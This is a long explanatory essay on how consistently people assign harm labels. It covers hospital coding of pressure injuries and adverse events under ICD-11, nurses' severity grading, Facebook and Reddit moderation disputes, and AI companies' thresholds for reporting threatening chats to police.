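Pressure injuries, or bedsores, are damage to the skin and underlying tissue from prolonged pressure. Clinicians grade most of them from stage I (reddened skin) to stage IV (the deepest damage). Australian health authorities treat those acquired in hospital as a sign of poor care, so a hospital can look safer when the code for a pressure injury is missing from a patient's record.

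For *Clinical Coders' Perspectives on Pressure Injury Coding in Acute Care Services* (2022), Weller, Turnour and colleagues interviewed 16 coders at four health services in Melbourne. Nurses there sometimes wrote "wound", "blister" or "skin lesion" instead of "pressure injury", the term used in the classification. Those words may be enough for the next nurse, who can look at the patient's heel, but not for a coder, because a wound might also be a burn or the result of radiotherapy.

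To code the injury, a coder needs a definite diagnosis, the stage and location, a record of whether the patient arrived with it, an assessment and a plan of care. The wound chart at a private hospital consisted of tick boxes and body diagrams, with too little space for a written assessment and plan, so coders could not code from it even when it showed where the injury was. One coder said she could not define stages 1, 2 and 3 from memory and did not need to, because she only copied the stage from the notes.

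Coders usually spent about 15 minutes on a query to a nurse or doctor and waited a couple of days for a reply. All the participants said they sent queries only when the answer could increase funding. One coder said a diagnosis can change the payment for an admission by as much as $10,000. Often, though, a pressure injury makes no difference. If the admission already qualifies for the maximum payment, or the insurer pays a flat daily rate, the "blister" may never be coded as a pressure injury. One coder acknowledged that this left a gap "with the quality side of things".

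The missing injuries are therefore unlikely to be a random sample. Internal audits may add to the imbalance, since coders said the audits mainly served revenue. At one hospital, software ranked each day's records by how much a correction might change the payment, and flagged about five for review. Another hospital had started a quality audit, in which a specialist nurse checked records of unspecified injuries to see whether the injuries were pressure injuries.

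The coders described looking harder for evidence when money was at stake. That does not mean they invented diagnoses, and the extra scrutiny can make those records more accurate. Private insurers also check codes before paying, which gives hospitals a reason not to overstate them. Still, the study cannot rule out deliberate exaggeration, because coders might not have admitted it to an interviewer.

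A change to the coding rules also affected the count of pressure injuries. Coding an injury once required only a documented care plan. Under a later edition of the Australian standard, coders looked for evidence that staff had carried out the plan. One experienced coder said recorded injuries would have dropped significantly as a result. Weller and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake such a drop for better care, but give no figures for its size.

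### Checking codes against charts

Researchers often test codes for adverse events (harm from medical care) by rereading patients' charts. Connolly, Kirwan and Matthews (2024), in *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews*, collected 56 such studies from 12 countries. In 31, the coded data did not accurately represent how often adverse events occurred, and in 11 they did. Another 10 had moderate or mixed results. In the remaining four, the codes were useful for spotting possible problems but not for public reporting or judging a hospital's performance.

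The studies had no common standard for accuracy, and the review relied partly on each research team's own judgment of whether its system was accurate. One system that the review lists as accurate detected only 41 percent of the adverse events, and 18 percent of the cases it flagged were actual adverse events. Its overall accuracy was 86 percent because most patients had no adverse event.

Codes can also give nearly the right total while identifying some of the wrong patients. In a study led by Bensley, chart reviewers found 27 strokes around the time of surgery, and the codes showed 26. Only 18 strokes appeared in both. A stroke rate based on the codes would have been nearly correct, but anyone who used them to find patients would have missed a third of the strokes and included eight patients who had not had one.

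In another study from the review, Utter and colleagues checked 249 records with a code for an accidental puncture or laceration. The code was correct under the coding rules in 91 percent of them. The figure fell to 68 percent when the researchers counted only injuries with clinical consequences. The coders had mostly applied their definition correctly, but that definition included small cuts that a safety researcher might not consider harm.

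In 24 of the 56 studies, researchers looked only at charts that the codes had flagged, so they could not find harm that coders had missed. Hougland and colleagues looked for adverse drug events in a random sample of charts as well as in flagged ones. Coders had recorded 32 of the 58 events that brought someone to hospital (55 percent), but only 23 of the 224 that happened during a stay (10 percent). A likely reason is that doctors have to name the problem that caused an admission, while a drug reaction on the ward may appear only as a changed prescription.

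A chart is an imperfect standard too. If nobody wrote the event down, neither the coder nor the researcher will find it.

### Harm, cause and mode

The latest revision of the classification, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022 and gives coders a more detailed way to record harm from care. Its three-part model uses one code for the harm, one for the cause (a drug, procedure, device or other aspect of care) and one for the mode, which is how the cause did the damage. Eastwood, Khair and Southern (2022), in *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model*, explain three questions that a coder asks before using it:

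1. Did the patient experience an event or develop a condition in the context of healthcare?
2. Does the record document a causal link to a drug, device, procedure or other aspect of care?
3. Did the patient suffer actual injury or harm?

The coder uses all three parts only if every answer is yes. These examples come from the same article.

| What the chart describes | Result of the questions | What the coder records |
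|---|---|---|
| A surgeon removing a gallbladder cuts the liver and stitches it | Three yeses | Minor liver laceration; abdominal procedure; cut, puncture or tear |
| An irregular heartbeat starts three days after a knee replacement | No documented causal link | The heart condition, with a note that it began after surgery |
| A patient falls on leaving the bathroom and is unhurt | No harm | A fall without documented injury |
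| A man takes two versions of the same statin for two weeks, and a blood test finds no damage | No harm | An overdose without injury |

For the liver injury, the coder joins the three codes into a cluster, NB91.11/PK80.32/PL11.0.

The second question often depends on a single connecting term. Januel, Southern and Ghali (2023), in *Interpreting and coding causal relationships for quality and safety using ICD-11*, reproduce the official list of these terms. "Due to", "caused by" and "secondary to" imply a cause, while "associated with" leaves causation unclear. "After", "following" and "postoperative" indicate only timing. Some coding systems have treated "postoperative" as causal, so a coder trained on one of them might record harm where a coder following ICD-11 would not.

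The list also counts "possibly secondary to" as a causal term. This is a judgement call, based on the view that a clinician who writes it is inferring a cause. An unsure doctor who uses the phrase may therefore produce a record of harm from surgery, while one who writes "postoperative pneumonia" will not, even if that doctor is sure the operation caused it.

Coders can infer a cause without such a word when the harm could not have occurred otherwise, as with an infected surgical wound or a pool of blood at the site of a hip replacement. Recognising these cases takes some clinical knowledge. A coder who is unsure should look for more evidence or ask the clinician, and if the doubt remains, code each condition separately. ICD-11 thus gives coders more reasons to send the kind of query that Alberta's urban hospitals discouraged.

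### How coders did with ICD-11

Eastwood, Southern and colleagues (2022), in *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, had six coders recode about 2,900 charts from three Calgary hospitals with a 2018 draft of ICD-11. The coders first had 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice. To measure agreement, the researchers compared the main condition that two coders chose for the same charts. After 40 charts, kappa was 0.50. The coders discussed their differences and consulted experts, and after 60 charts kappa reached 0.88. Both figures measure agreement on broad headings, such as heart attack, rather than on the exact type.

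Harm was much harder. Nurses reviewed the charts independently, without seeing the codes. In an early analysis of 1,009 records from one hospital, the coders had recorded harm from care in 88. Measured against the nurses' review, their sensitivity (the share of harmful cases they caught) was 31.3 percent and their specificity (the share of harmless cases they left uncoded) was 94.6 percent. The full comparison must have looked roughly like this:

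| | Coder: harm | Coder: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: harm | 40 | 88 | 128 |
| Nurse: no harm | 48 | 833 | 881 |
| Total | 88 | 921 | 1,009 |

The nurses therefore agreed with about 45 percent of the harms that coders recorded. The paper reports this figure as the negative predictive value and 90.5 percent as the positive predictive value, but the counts fit only if the two are swapped. Coders and nurses agreed on about 87 percent of records, with a kappa of about 0.30.

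The researchers gave neither team definitions of the individual harms. Coders relied on the ICD-10 rules they knew, and nurses on clinical knowledge. Eastwood and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the low sensitivity. The draft ICD-11 rules were also still changing. The result is good evidence that the two professions identified different cases as harm, but weak evidence about how well coders would apply a definition given to both teams.

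China tested ICD-11 on a larger scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* that 56 hospitals used it to code 3.7 million diagnoses in two months. The accuracy figures come from an exam after a two-day online course, not from those records. The researchers picked one participant at random from each of 58 hospitals and marked their answers to 25 short cases.

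On average, 92.2 percent of the answers had the right principal code, and 82.9 percent were fully correct, including any additional codes. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.79. Only 30 of the 58 coders (51.7 percent) gave a fully correct answer on the one case that required the three-part model.

In that case, the antibiotic gentamicin, given at a normal dose, caused a patient to lose hearing. The description stated the cause, and the instructions required the three-part model, so coders did not have to decide whether it applied. Forty-seven got the harm right, but 17 of those omitted or misidentified the cause or mode. Real charts seldom state causes so plainly, but one exam question after two days of training is a poor guide to what experienced coders could achieve.

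### Grades of severity

Hospital staff who report an incident usually also grade the harm. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (2020), Lee, Yoon and colleagues asked 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals to grade the harm in nine written scenarios on a seven-grade scale. The grades ran from two kinds of near miss, through no harm, mild harm, moderate harm and severe harm, to a "sentinel event", an error that may have contributed to a death. The table shows how many nurses chose each grade in four of the scenarios, with the two near-miss grades combined. A few nurses skipped questions.

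| Scenario | Near miss | No harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Sentinel event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on the wrong site | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 72 | 203 |
| Allergy to a contrast agent | 5 | 8 | 17 | 131 | 115 | 9 |
| Mislabelled specimen | 3 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 66 | 103 |
| Medication at the wrong time | 64 | 91 | 107 | 18 | 6 | 1 |

Fleiss' kappa across all nine scenarios was 0.21. Working from the published counts, two nurses chosen at random would give the same grade about 36 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance:

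*κ = (0.361 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.20*

The nurses' agreement was no better than fair (kappa = 0.28) on the simpler question of whether the harm was permanent, temporary or of unknown duration.

This kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, so a disagreement between mild and moderate counts the same as one between a near miss and a death. Many of the nurses' disagreements were between neighbouring grades, but for the mislabelled specimen, over a third chose moderate harm and over a third chose a sentinel event. An error like that can cause no harm or lead to treatment for somebody else's disease. Some nurses may have graded the harm described and others the harm that could follow.

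Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. Nearly all the nurses had received some training in patient safety, but only 63 percent said it had covered incident grades. Lee and colleagues did not test whether training would help. They compare their result with kappas of 0.45 and 0.48 from earlier studies, but those studies used a five-grade American scale, which makes agreement easier. The kappa of 0.45 also came from quality, risk and safety managers, who were more used to grading.

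The wording of the scale may have contributed too. "Mild harm" included errors that reached the patient and required monitoring to confirm that they had caused no harm. The man who took a double dose of his statin suffered mild harm by that definition, because a doctor ordered a blood test to check that he was well. The article on the ICD-11 algorithm calls the same case a near miss, but the Korean scale used "near miss" only for errors that never reached the patient. A nurse who followed the ordinary meaning of "mild harm" would grade his case differently from one who followed the written definition.

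Patients and staff can also grade the same event differently. In *Getting the whole story* (2021), Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues matched complaints at a large London hospital with staff incident reports and found 446 events in both. Patients described greater harm than staff in about 60 percent of them. Of the 78 events that patients described as causing major harm or death, staff had recorded 69 percent as a near miss, no harm or low harm. Patients described major harm or death in every event where staff did.

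A researcher, rather than the patients themselves, assigned the grades from the complaint letters, using the same scale as staff. People who feel badly hurt are also more likely to complain. Timing may explain part of the gap, because staff generally report soon after an event, while a complaint can reflect months of consequences. A "low harm" grade that was reasonable on the day could therefore be wrong by the time the patient wrote.

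### Two kappas from English prisons

The kappa of 0.12 mentioned earlier comes from *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). General practitioners (GPs) read the medical records of 7,147 people in 18 prisons and wrote an account of any harm from healthcare that looked avoidable. A study team with expertise in patient safety then assessed the accounts. The researchers measured agreement on whether avoidable harm was present, between pairs of GPs and between the GPs and the study team.

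The paper does not give the agreement expected by chance, but rearranging the formula for kappa recovers it:

*Pₑ = (Pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.929 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 0.919*

| Comparison | Cases | Agreement | Kappa (95% interval) | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP with GP | 3,447 | 92.9% | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.17) | 91.9% |
| GPs with study team | 335 | 69.0% | 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) | 50.8% |

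Two GPs who reported harm at these rates without reading any records would have agreed about 92 percent of the time. Reading the records raised agreement by only one percentage point. The GPs disagreed on about 245 cases. If the GPs in each pair reported harm about equally often, each did so in roughly 4 percent of cases, and both reported harm in only about two dozen cases. McFadzean and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement does not show that the GPs detected harm accurately.

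Kappa was higher between the GPs and the study team than among the GPs. The 335 cases included many that a GP had already picked out, so harm was much more common among them and chance agreement was lower. The higher kappa therefore does not mean that the GPs' idea of harm was closer to the team's than to one another's.

The GPs and the team disagreed on about 104 of the 335 cases, often because the GPs proposed harm where the team saw substandard care that had not hurt anyone. The two groups seem to have defined harm differently, disagreeing over whether a lapse in care is itself a harm, but the study's design probably explains some of the pattern. The researchers had trained the GPs to include anything they suspected, so that the team could filter the cases later. The GPs also wrote up only cases in which they saw an incident, so the team had few chances to find harm the GPs had missed.

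The two sides also had different information, because the GPs read the whole medical record while the team classified the written accounts and inferred nothing beyond what they stated. A GP who had seen months of worsening symptoms might have had good grounds for suspecting harm but left some of them out of the account.

The study's main result is an estimated 2,241 cases of avoidable harm per 100,000 patient-years, based on the 247 cases that remained after the team's review. If the team had counted more cases of poor care as harm, the estimate would have been higher.

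Two members of the team settled the severity grades together, so nobody measured agreement between graders. They classed 157 of the 247 cases as moderate, meaning short-term harm that required further treatment. One case they classed as "mild" involved a prisoner who overdosed on stockpiled painkillers, went to an emergency department for blood tests and fluids, and returned the same day. Another grader could reasonably have counted the fluids as further treatment and classed the harm as moderate. The team left the severity of four cases as "unclear". In one, a hospital abandoned tests for suspected cancer because the patient was in double handcuffs, and he left prison before anyone had investigated.

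### What carries over to AI harm labels

ICD-11's separation of harm, cause and mode would suit reports of AI harm, and the AgentDoG monitor already uses three separate fields in a similar way. The Chinese exam suggests that each added field is another point on which people can disagree, so an organisation using such a scheme should measure agreement on every field as well as on the whole label.

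The rule about causal wording could also apply to AI harm labels. If a man injured himself the day after a long conversation with a chatbot, a reviewer following ICD-11's approach would record the injury and the timing, but would add the chatbot as a cause only if someone had documented a link. In a hospital, a clinician who has examined the patient does this. AI developers often have no equivalent, so a strict version of the rule could leave them with almost no recorded harms.

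Hospital severity grades are harder to adapt for AI annotation. A nurse can usually find out whether a patient needed stitches or a longer stay. An annotator who reads a request for bomb-making instructions rarely learns what the user did next, so she has to grade what might happen. The kappas from hospital studies therefore don't predict how well AI annotators would agree.

Coders also have more support than most moderators and annotators. Canadian coders must pass a national exam and continue their education. New coders in Melbourne have their work checked for about a year. Australian coders can send difficult cases to state and national bodies, whose published answers are binding. Misreadings persist despite this support, which is a reason to doubt that training and detailed rules would eliminate them elsewhere. But coders rely on notes that other people wrote for another purpose, a source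 of error that moderators avoid when they can see the content itself.

The clinician query has no exact equivalent in moderation, because the author of an ambiguous post may be unavailable or have a reason to lie. It is more useful for a moderator to ask the policy team what the rule means, if the vendor provides a way to do so. The Melbourne interviews suggest recording which questions reviewers decide not to ask, since these may concern a particular kind of case.

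A hospital's income can depend on the code it assigns, whereas an annotator typically earns the same for "harassment" as for "no violation". But if a manager refuses to pay for labels that differ from the majority, annotators have a reason to guess what others will choose.

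## What content moderators do with a label

A moderator's label usually determines whether a post stays up, and it can also determine whether the author gets a warning, loses their account or is contacted by the police.

Social media companies typically remove posts and suspend accounts, temporarily or permanently, according to Blackwell's *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study based on workshops with 33 people who work on moderation. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so an AI company has no public post to remove and acts against the account instead. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company may warn users it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Reviewers can also escalate a case to someone with more authority, or do nothing.

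### One meme, three labels

In 2018, Facebook gave its moderators four options for "cruel and insensitive" posts. According to BuzzFeed News, they could delete a post, mark it as cruel (which blurred the image and sent the author a warning), mark it as insensitive (which sent the warning without the blur) or leave it alone.

In August 2018, Senator John McCain died of a brain tumour at 81, and people posted memes mocking the tumour. Facebook's rules treated mockery of a "premature" death differently from mockery of other deaths, and a separate rule protected people with serious illnesses. A moderator could therefore class the same meme as mockery of a premature death, of another kind of death, or of a serious illness.

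| How the moderator classes the meme | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Mocking a premature death | Marked as cruel |
| Mocking any other death | Left up |
| Mocking a serious illness | Marked as cruel |

Moderators had no definition of "premature death". One told BuzzFeed News that people seemed to consider all deaths premature, including that of the singer Aretha Franklin, who died of a tumour at 76. Another recalled a debate over whether McCain's death could be premature when he had outlived the average American man.

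Managers at Cognizant, a contractor that employed many of the moderators, did not ask Facebook what the term meant until after McCain's televised funeral. A few months later, Facebook defined it as a death with an external cause, such as an accident, murder or suicide. In ordinary English, a woman who dies of cancer at 30 has died prematurely, while a man of 95 who dies in a car crash arguably has not. Facebook's definition reverses both answers, so moderators could hardly have worked it out from the words alone. It is unclear whether the policy writers had always meant this or decided only when asked. If they had not settled on a meaning in 2018, the moderators were supplying a missing definition rather than misreading an existing one.

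The new definition meant that users could mock McCain for dying but not for having cancer. A meme about a fatal tumour mocks him for both, so the moderator's decision still depends on which rule they apply. Moderators had also marked as cruel a headline from the satirical site The Onion, "Trump Bestows Medal Of Honor On McCain's Tumor", although it at least partly mocks Trump.

Sometimes the builders departed from their own wording. After a gunman killed the rapper XXXTentacion in June 2018, team leaders at Cognizant told moderators to mark posts mocking his death as cruel, even those that called him an abuser. Facebook then reversed this, reasoning that he was a "violent criminal" and so exempt from protection. But the written exemption covered people convicted of violent or sexual crimes, and he had died awaiting trial. According to one former moderator, colleagues then began to allow cruel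 jokes about murder in general as long as he was the punchline. Whether a joke led to a warning could therefore change from week to week while the written rule stayed the same.

### An action, then a reason

The most detailed account of how Facebook's contractors worked with labels is *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019), and Meta has since moved much of its review to AI. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former Cognizant employees in Phoenix, Arizona, where about 1,000 people moderated content for Facebook. A Facebook spokeswoman told him that their stories did not reflect the daily experience of most of its contractors.

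A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel decided whether each post broke the rules and, if so, which one. If he correctly removed a post but chose the "wrong" reason, his accuracy score fell. He spent less than 30 seconds on each item and reviewed up to 400 a day.

The strict rule about reasons has a justification, since a classifier may later train on the reason codes. But a moderator who removes a threat under a neighbouring category loses one point, the same as a moderator who leaves it online, even though these are quite different events.

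Miguel's accuracy score was based on 50 or 60 decisions that Facebook randomly selected from the 1,500 or so he made each week. A quality assurance worker at Cognizant, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, reviewed them, and Facebook's own employees audited a subset of the quality worker's decisions. The target was 95 percent. Cognizant as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and moderators who fell below 95 were at risk of losing their jobs.

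With 50 audited posts, two errors give a score of 96 and three give a score of 94. Suppose that auditors would agree with exactly 95 percent of a moderator's decisions if they checked them all. Her chance of having no more than two errors in the weekly sample is

*0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.05² × 0.95⁴⁸ = 0.54*

She would therefore miss the target in 46 percent of weeks by chance alone. A moderator whose true rate was 97 percent would miss it in about 19 percent of weeks, and one whose true rate was 92 percent would reach it in about 23 percent. One week's score is a poor guide to a moderator's true rate, but several months of scores are more informative.

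Auditors and moderators could also be working from different versions of the rules. Newton lists the public community standards, longer internal guidelines, a 15,000-word supplement called "Known Questions", the moderators' own discussions, and near-daily guidance on an internal social network. That network ranked posts by engagement rather than date. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed.

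Under a January 2019 policy update, moderators had to consider recent romantic upheaval when someone expressed hatred of a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rules unless it followed news of a breakup. A moderator who had missed the update could lose a point for correctly applying the old rule.

### Why it pays to predict the auditor

A moderator's decision counted as an error if an auditor disagreed with it. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel told Newton. He said that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

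When moderators and auditors read a rule the same way, applying the definition and predicting the auditor's decision lead to the same label. They can lead to different labels when a moderator knows that the auditor reads the rule differently. For example, a moderator may think the written definition of harassment covers the post calling Councillor Dale a gutless, lying clown, but know from experience that the auditors in her office let insults to politicians pass. If the auditor samples the post, she loses a point for following the definition but keeps it for labeling the post as the auditor would, in which case the problem doesn't appear in the office's accuracy figure.

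When auditors score a moderator's reason as well as her action, this can lead her to leave up a post that she believes most auditors would remove. Suppose she estimates the auditor's likely answers for another post as follows (the figures are invented).

| Choice | Chance that the auditor makes the same choice |
|---|---|
| Remove as harassment | 30% |
| Remove as hate speech | 30% |
| Leave up | 40% |

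There is a 60 percent chance that the auditor will remove the post. Yet a moderator who wants to protect her score should leave it up, because a removal counts as correct only if she also guesses the auditor's reason, while "no violation" needs no reason. This incentive is strongest where two categories overlap, which is also where the choice of reason matters least to the people reading the post. A company could avoid it by scoring the action and the reason separately.

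Moderators could contest an error, which they called "getting the point back". Because the quality worker decided what counted as an error, moderators had good reason to appeal every one. Cognizant later required them to get a more senior contractor's approval first. Two former quality workers told Newton that moderators regularly lobbied them to change decisions, although the rules forbade it. One said moderators had waited for him in the car park and threatened to beat him up.

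Appeals of this kind could have exposed unclear definitions if they had reached the people who wrote the policy. But the moderators Newton asked said Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. Staff at the office then made up their own rules. Three former moderators recalled that when the community standards did not explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation, a team leader declared that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers depressed the skin. Only an audit by someone from Facebook could have revealed that the team leader had made up this test.

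Newton's interviews establish what the incentive was and that at least some moderators understood it, but nobody measured how often moderators chose a label they thought was wrong. For *Interpretation Makes All the Difference*, Gan (2023) interviewed moderators at another platform, TikTok, and concluded that company culture there also gave them incentives to conform to its guidelines and norms when making decisions. A platform may want this conformity when its norms match its written policy.

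### Disputed decisions on Reddit

Volunteers run Reddit's communities, and some communities publish a log of every moderation decision. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 of these communities. The logs cover five years and end in November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT might have started to change how moderators worked. People took 56 percent of the actions and bots took the rest.

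The researchers grouped all the actions on one comment into a case. They called a case disputed if one moderator had approved the comment and another had removed it. A bot could be one of the two. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5 percent of the actions, which the paper describes as one case in seven.

That description may overstate the share of comments that are disputed. A disputed comment has at least two actions by definition, while many others have only one, so disputed comments account for a larger share of actions than of comments. If the 578,251 disputed entries are actions, as the paper states, they concern at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or one in thirteen.

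The definition also leaves out disagreement about labels. If two moderators both remove a comment, one for trolling and the other for harassment, they do not disagree under this definition, although on Facebook one of them could have lost a point. Two moderators might also agree that a comment is trolling but disagree about whether their community should tolerate it.

Alipour and colleagues sorted the reasons recorded in the log to see which rules led to disputes. Only 594,000 comments, about 16 percent, had a reason the researchers could interpret. Trolling accounted for almost 10 percent of the disputed cases and 5 percent of the undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of one community joining another's discussions to manipulate them) also made up larger shares of the disputed cases. Suicide accounted for only 1.5 percent of the disputed cases but hardly ever appeared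 among the undisputed ones. Moderators seldom disputed spam or formatting violations. Identifying trolling requires judging what a comment's author intended, which isn't necessary when checking whether a title is too long.

Crude keyword filters caused many of the disputes. One bot removed a comment about body fat because the commenter self-identified as a "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms. Another removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a filter for a ban on transgender topics. Human moderators could see at once that the filter had misfired. We can learn little from these cases about how people interpret "racism" or "transgender topic".

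The paper gives two figures for the bots' share of the disputes that are hard to reconcile. By one count, bots took part in 46 percent of the disputed cases, but by another, 87 percent of the disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human. Both suggest that much of the disagreement was between people and simple software.

Alipour and colleagues separated the two kinds of dispute by estimating how far the text of a comment reveals the final decision. They trained a language model to predict the decision from the text and compared its prediction with a baseline that ignored the text:

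*score = log₂(probability of the final decision, given the text) − log₂(probability without the text)*

The sample contained equal numbers of approvals and removals, so the baseline was close to 0.5. The score is about 0.7 if the text raises the model's probability for the actual decision to 0.8, and about −0.7 if the text lowers it to 0.3.

Using only a comment's text, the model predicted the outcome less well for disputes among human moderators than for undisputed human decisions, and better for cases where humans had overruled bots. A bot decision that a human overrules is therefore usually an obvious mistake, while disputes between people tend to involve comments that are hard to judge from their text. The moderators may have found these comments easier to judge than the model did, because they could read the rest of the thread and might know the author.

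The researchers also asked six language models to approve or remove 24,000 comments, given each community's description and rules. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 0.51 on disputes between humans, where random guessing scores about 0.5, and only 0.61 on undisputed human decisions. Alipour and colleagues argue that better models may not solve the problem, because the disputed cases are hard in themselves. But the low score on undisputed cases suggests that the models lacked information such as the surrounding conversation. The models were also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

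In 11,587 pairs of contrary decisions by two people, the moderator who overruled the other had, on average, 51 more days of experience in the role. Alipour and colleagues read this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference among moderators whose start dates span more than a decade, and the researchers treated the last decision on each comment as the correct one. Senior moderators may instead be more willing to overrule someone. The log does not include the private discussions in which moderators might have explained their reasons.

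The 24 communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and most dealt with politics or other controversial subjects. The proportion of disputes could be quite different in a gardening group.

### When a machine decides first

On Reddit, a human moderator often sees a comment only after a bot has removed it. The removal could lead the moderator to read the comment less carefully or reach a different conclusion than they otherwise would have. A classifier's label could affect a reviewer at a social media company in the same way.

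The Reddit figures do not establish that moderators resist such influence. Where a bot acted first and a human had the last word, 93 percent of the sequences were a bot removal followed directly by a human approval, but the researchers selected these cases because one decision had contradicted another. If a moderator reviewed a bot's removal and accepted it, the case counted as undisputed, as did removals that no human ever examined.

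In political communities, filters removed comments containing words such as "idiot" or "insane", including one by a user who described himself as scrolling "like an idiot". Human moderators rarely reversed these removals, perhaps because they wanted a strict standard, trusted the bot too readily or never saw the comments.

A fair test would give two similar groups of moderators the same comments and show the machine's labels to only one group. If the labels improved decisions, that group would do better on comments the machine had labelled correctly and no worse on those it had labelled wrongly. The wrongly labelled comments matter most, because a moderator who agrees with a correct label may have been influenced by it or reached the same judgement independently. Researchers could test explanations in the same way, by showing one group the label alone and the other the label with the words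 that triggered it. They could also time each decision, since a reviewer who works faster with a label may be using it as evidence or just copying it.

### When a chat reaches the police

A developer can also tell the police if a chatbot conversation suggests that somebody may be planning an attack, but a label such as "violence" is not enough for that. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a series of decisions with different tests.

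| Stage | What reviewers or software assess | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Whether there are signs of a violation or harmful activity | The system flags the conversation or account |
| Human review | Whether the user broke the rules or may carry out an act of violence | Dismissal, a ban or escalation |
| In-depth investigation | The overall level of risk, using structured criteria | OpenAI tells the police if the risk to others is imminent and credible |

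When OpenAI bans a user for violence, it usually tells no one but the user. Someone who pressed ChatGPT for bomb-making instructions out of bravado could lose their account without showing any sign of an imminent attack. A reviewer deciding whether a conversation breaks the rules and an investigator deciding whether anyone is in danger can therefore reach different answers without disagreeing.

The two tests gave different results in the case of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people there and wounded several others, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

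O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter dated 26 February that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers had then considered both whether it broke the usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police because, O'Leary wrote, the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

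According to The Next Web (2026), which credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate, about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence scenarios. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" and decided against it.

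Lawsuits go further, claiming that OpenAI's safety experts had judged the account a credible risk of gun violence and that the company overruled them, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that later suits blame OpenAI's global affairs team for rejecting the recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued the company in California over the failure to warn the police. These are allegations, and the reports include no court findings on them.

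The public record does not establish that reviewers and leaders in the Tumbler Ridge case understood "imminent" differently. They may have shared a definition and disagreed about the facts, or the reviewers may have been describing a danger while the leaders applied a stricter test for reporting one. If the lawsuits are right, concern for the company's image influenced the decision, and its definitions had little to do with it. There is also no sign of a dispute over whether the account broke the rules.

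The case shows that a change in the referral threshold can lead to a different action on the same account, even when its contents and the judgement that it broke the rules have not changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria with the help of mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The newer criteria allow for users who pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under these criteria if it discovered the account now.

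Revised criteria help only if someone applies them to the right cases. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, but she did not mention in it any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the authorities released the attacker's name. The company promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

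### Another company's test

Anthropic uses different terms to describe its power to tell the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a privacy policy that took effect on 10 September 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic may share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".

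Anthropic's quoted wording covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent, so a plan to burn down an empty warehouse next year might qualify under it but not under OpenAI's. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's wording comes from a privacy policy, which sets out what the company is allowed to disclose, while OpenAI's statement describes when it does disclose. Anthropic's reviewers may follow a narrower internal rule.

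In a Florida case, this process led to an arrest. On 26 September 2026, a woman allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Investigators reported that Anthropic's system monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that her statements went to a human review team because of their severity. The team told the police. Citing the local station WINK News, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that Anthropic had concluded the threat was credible. These details come from the authorities and the press, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by early October.

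The sheriff said the woman later described using AI like a "diary". The sentence about shooting up an office contains a threat whoever reads it, but someone who thinks she is writing in a diary may not intend to threaten anyone. Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The court will apply that law's definition of a threat, which may not match Anthropic's usage rules or its test for disclosure. Anthropic did not have to decide whether she had committed a crime before reporting the chat.

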